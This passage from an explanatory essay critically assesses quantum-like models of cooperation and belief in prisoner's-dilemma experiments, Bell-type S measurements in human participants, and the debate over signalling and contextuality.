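2. A unitary operation, built from the payoffs and a tendency to match one's own action to the expected one, changes the amplitudes.
3. The probability of cooperating is the sum of the squared moduli of the two amplitudes for cooperative actions.

If the player does not know the opponent's move, the contributions from both beliefs are added before squaring, so they can reinforce each other. This interference depends on the strength of the matching tendency and disappears when that strength is zero. Pothos and Busemeyer call the strength γ, but it is unrelated to the EWL parameter. It links a belief and an action in one player's mind and does not link the two players.

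Fitted to the replication, the model predicts cooperation rates of 18% and 28% for informed players and 35% for uninformed ones, against observed rates of 9%, 16% and 34%. Adjusting the parameters cannot remove the mismatch. In the model, an uninformed player's state is a combination of the two informed states, with weights whose squares add up to 1, and the same operation acts on all three. The cooperation rate is the squared length of the part of the resulting state that corresponds to cooperation, so the uninformed rate cannot exceed the sum of the two informed rates. That sum is 25% in the replication and 19% in the original study, but uninformed players cooperated 34% and 37% of the time. Busemeyer and colleagues use a similar limit against a rival model by Yukalov and Sornette, but it applies to this one too.

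Martínez-Martínez and Sánchez-Burillo's 2016 model does reproduce the replication's rates of 9%, 16% and 34%, but it has three free parameters, one for each rate. It mixes quantum evolution with ordinary random transitions. It avoids the limit because a player's attention can switch between the other player's possible moves only when the move is unknown. The uninformed player therefore decides by a different process, as the classical explanation also assumes.

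Busemeyer and colleagues compare eight quantum models on five findings of this kind. Pothos and Busemeyer's model covers three, and none covers all five. The comparison includes no classical models, so it cannot show whether a quantum model is needed to explain the data.

### Asking people what they expect

Other experiments asked players to predict the other player's move before acting. In two experiments by Rachel Croson, making a prediction reduced cooperation from 77.5% to 55% in one and from 62.5% to 42.5% in the other. In a sequential dilemma studied by Blanco and colleagues, it raised cooperation among first movers from 27.5% to 55%.

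In *A quantum-like model for complementarity of preferences and beliefs in dilemma games*, Denolf, Martínez-Martínez and colleagues (2016) built a quantum model of the sequential results. They treat beliefs and preferences as complementary, like two properties of a particle that can't be measured at the same time, so that asking about one changes the other. With three fitted parameters, the model reproduced the data closely.

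The payoffs suggest a simpler explanation. In the sequential game, a first mover who defects gets 10. One who cooperates gets 14 if the second mover cooperates and 7 if not, so cooperating pays more on average when the chance of a cooperative reply is above about 43%. Players who had to make a prediction expected about 51% of second movers to cooperate. In Croson's simultaneous games, defecting paid more whatever the other player did. If stating a belief makes people think more about their payoffs given that belief, it should raise cooperation in the sequential game and lower it in the simultaneous ones, which is what happened. Blanco and colleagues suggested that this difference in best replies explains the opposite results.

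In another group, first movers learned how many second movers in their session had cooperated. These first movers cooperated 56.7% of the time, almost the same rate as those who had only made a prediction. That fits the idea that thinking about the others' likely response was what mattered.

Some quantum models also predict, whatever the values of their fitted parameters, that the probability of a person's prediction and action disagreeing is the same whether the experimenter asks for the prediction or the action first. Jiri Tesar's data from 2020 satisfied this condition, even though cooperation was 65% when players acted first and 42% when they predicted first. This is a stricter test than fitting three rates, but a classical model can also pass it, such as one in which people give the same answer to the second question as to the first with a fixed probability, whichever question comes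 first.

### What a Bell-type inequality tests

Physicists usually express the results of tests like the cats-and-dogs game as a number, S. Let Alice receive one of two questions, a₁ or a₂, and Bob one of b₁ or b₂, each with two possible answers. For each pair of questions, let E be the probability that the answers agree minus the probability that they differ. Then

S = |E(a₁, b₁) + E(a₁, b₂) + E(a₂, b₁) − E(a₂, b₂)|

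In the cats-and-dogs game, the 75% limit for classical plans corresponds to S = 2, and the 85% that entangled particles make possible corresponds to S ≈ 2.83, the most that quantum theory allows.

The classical limit S ≤ 2, a Bell-type inequality, follows from three assumptions. Each player's answers to both questions exist in advance, neither player's answer depends on the question the other receives, and the choice of questions is independent of the answers. If S exceeds 2, at least one assumption is false. Physicists rule out influence between the players by separating the devices and choosing the questions at random.

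If Bob's question can influence Alice's answer, S can reach 4 without quantum effects. Alice only has to give the opposite answer to Bob's when the questions are a₂ and b₂, and the same answer otherwise. We can then conclude from S > 2 only that information passed between them.

### Waddup and colleagues' experiments

Waddup, Blasiak and colleagues (2021), in *Sensitivity to Context in Human Interactions*, measured S in people who imagined that a sheriff was questioning them and an associate about a crime. Each suspect received one of two questions and could confess or deny. The possible prison terms gave participants a reason to answer as the associate did, unless both suspects received their second question, in which case they had a reason to answer differently. The experimenters assumed that the hypothetical associate always gave the expected answer.

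Before answering, participants could check which question the associate would get, at some risk of a penalty. In the first experiment, with 100 people, between 63% and 69% checked when both suspects had their second question, compared with 13% to 33% for the other combinations.

Waddup and colleagues then fitted two models with three parameters each. In the classical model, the two suspects coordinate perfectly in advance but neither learns the other's question. In the quantum model, they coordinate as if by measuring a pair of entangled particles. The table adds a third three-parameter model, in which the participant knows the associate's question. Its parameters are the probabilities of agreeing with the associate on question a₁, on a₂ paired with b₁, and on a₂ paired with b₂. A smaller misfit means that the model fits the data better.

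| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed S | 3.00 | 2.46 |
| S in the best classical fit, without communication | 2 | 2 |
| S in the best quantum fit | 2.76 | 2.65 |
| Misfit of the classical model without communication | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Misfit of the quantum model | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Misfit of the classical model with a known question | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Waddup and colleagues report that the quantum model easily outperforms the first classical one. They acknowledge that a classical model with communication could also account for the results, and the third model, which allows communication, does so slightly better than the quantum one. The third model merely summarises the data, but it makes the assumption that matches the design, since participants could find out the associate's question.

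The second experiment, with 101 people, confirms that checking produced the high values. S averaged 2.75 on trials where the experimenters made participants check and 1.80 on trials where they prevented it. The S of 3 observed in the first experiment is also above the quantum maximum of 2.83, although its margin of error (2.73 to 3.23) includes that value.

The participants also completed an empathy questionnaire, which bears on Hanauske and colleagues' suggestion that entanglement might represent empathy. Those with higher empathy scores tended to have lower values of S (a correlation of −0.23), the opposite of what that suggestion predicts. Waddup and colleagues did not correct for the number of correlations they examined, so the finding is exploratory.

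### Signalling and the dispute over contextuality

Signalling means that one person's answers, taken alone, depend on the other's question. Suppose Alice denies the crime 80% of the time when Bob has question b₁ and 40% when he has b₂. Then information about Bob's question has reached her, and the argument for S ≤ 2 no longer applies.

Ehtibar Dzhafarov and his co-authors developed a test for data with signalling. They subtract a measure of signalling from S and check whether the result still exceeds 2. If it does, the data are contextual, meaning that the answers depend on the combination of questions beyond the direct influence that the subtraction removes. They criticise using a simple S test on human data because people routinely influence each other, so a raw S above 2 may reflect only that influence.

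Waddup and colleagues reply that they are interested in whether participants use information about the associate's question, so there is no reason to subtract its effects. They call this sensitivity to context and distinguish it from contextuality. They also calculated Dzhafarov's measure. On trials with checking it was 3.12 in the first experiment and 2.56 in the second. (The paper gives the signalling in the second as 0.08 in one place and 0.18 in another, but the measure exceeds 2 either way.)

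The correction detects only changes in overall answer rates, so passing the corrected test does not make a quantum explanation more likely here. In the first experiment, participants with question a₂ denied the crime 52.5% of the time when the associate had b₁ and 52% when the associate had b₂, so there was almost no signalling. Yet they agreed with the associate 91.5% of the time with b₁ and 26% with b₂. Half the trials encouraged denial and half encouraged confession, so reversing one's answer in both kinds of trial left the overall rate unchanged.

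In the first experiment, the measure reached 2.12 even on trials without checking. The simplified payoff tables in those trials differed according to the associate's question, which gave participants a clue to the question. When the second experiment used identical tables, the measure fell to 1.76.

### Evidence that would favour a quantum description

Evidence that two people share entanglement would have to come from a test in which they could not influence each other. The experimenter would separate them, then choose their questions at random and keep each person from learning anything about the other's question. If S exceeded 2 by more than chance would allow, the result would rule out every classical model in which the players agree on a plan beforehand. It would also rule out models in which they communicate, provided that the separation was effective.

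Devices can pass such a test. *What are the odds?*, a 2025 conference report, describes a game in which two players each had one of a pair of entangled trapped ions, held about two metres apart. The players had to colour the corners of a polygon with an odd number of sides, using different colours for neighbouring corners. They won more often than the best classical strategy permits, by about 26 standard errors. People have no known way to do this without entangled particles.

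*Testing Quantum Advantage in High-Frequency Trading with Market-Derived Nonlocal Games* (2026) builds games from historical market data and finds the best classical strategy before searching for entangled strategies that beat it. It finds such strategies in some settings, and their advantage persists in simulated trading on past data.

Two people's choices in an EWL game could not provide this kind of evidence, because, as van Enk and Pike observed, the referee measures both qubits together.

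Models such as Pothos and Busemeyer's do not claim that players share an entangled state, so measuring S between two people does not test them. They need to outperform classical models that account for how the experiments themselves affect people. The main classical models assume that learning the other player's move changes how a person decides, that stating a belief makes people act on it, or that people tend to repeat an earlier answer. The three conditions for a fitted γ apply here too.

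*Centipedes Leap into the Quantum Realm* (2025) does not meet this standard. It simulates a game in which players take turns deciding whether to continue or to stop and take the larger share. Entangled strategies keep cooperation going, as people do in experiments. The paper concludes that quantum algorithms can better model real play, but ordinary altruism would produce the same pattern.

Busemeyer and colleagues suggest an experiment that could rule out some of the quantum models. A player predicts the other's move, chooses an action, then predicts again before learning what the other did. In Pothos and Busemeyer's model and Tesar's, choosing an action disturbs the belief, so some players should change their prediction. Another quantum model, by Ozawa and Khrennikov, allows the second prediction to match the first every time. If nobody changed their prediction, the first two models would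 be wrong. If some did, a classical model in which people reconsider after acting could also explain the result.
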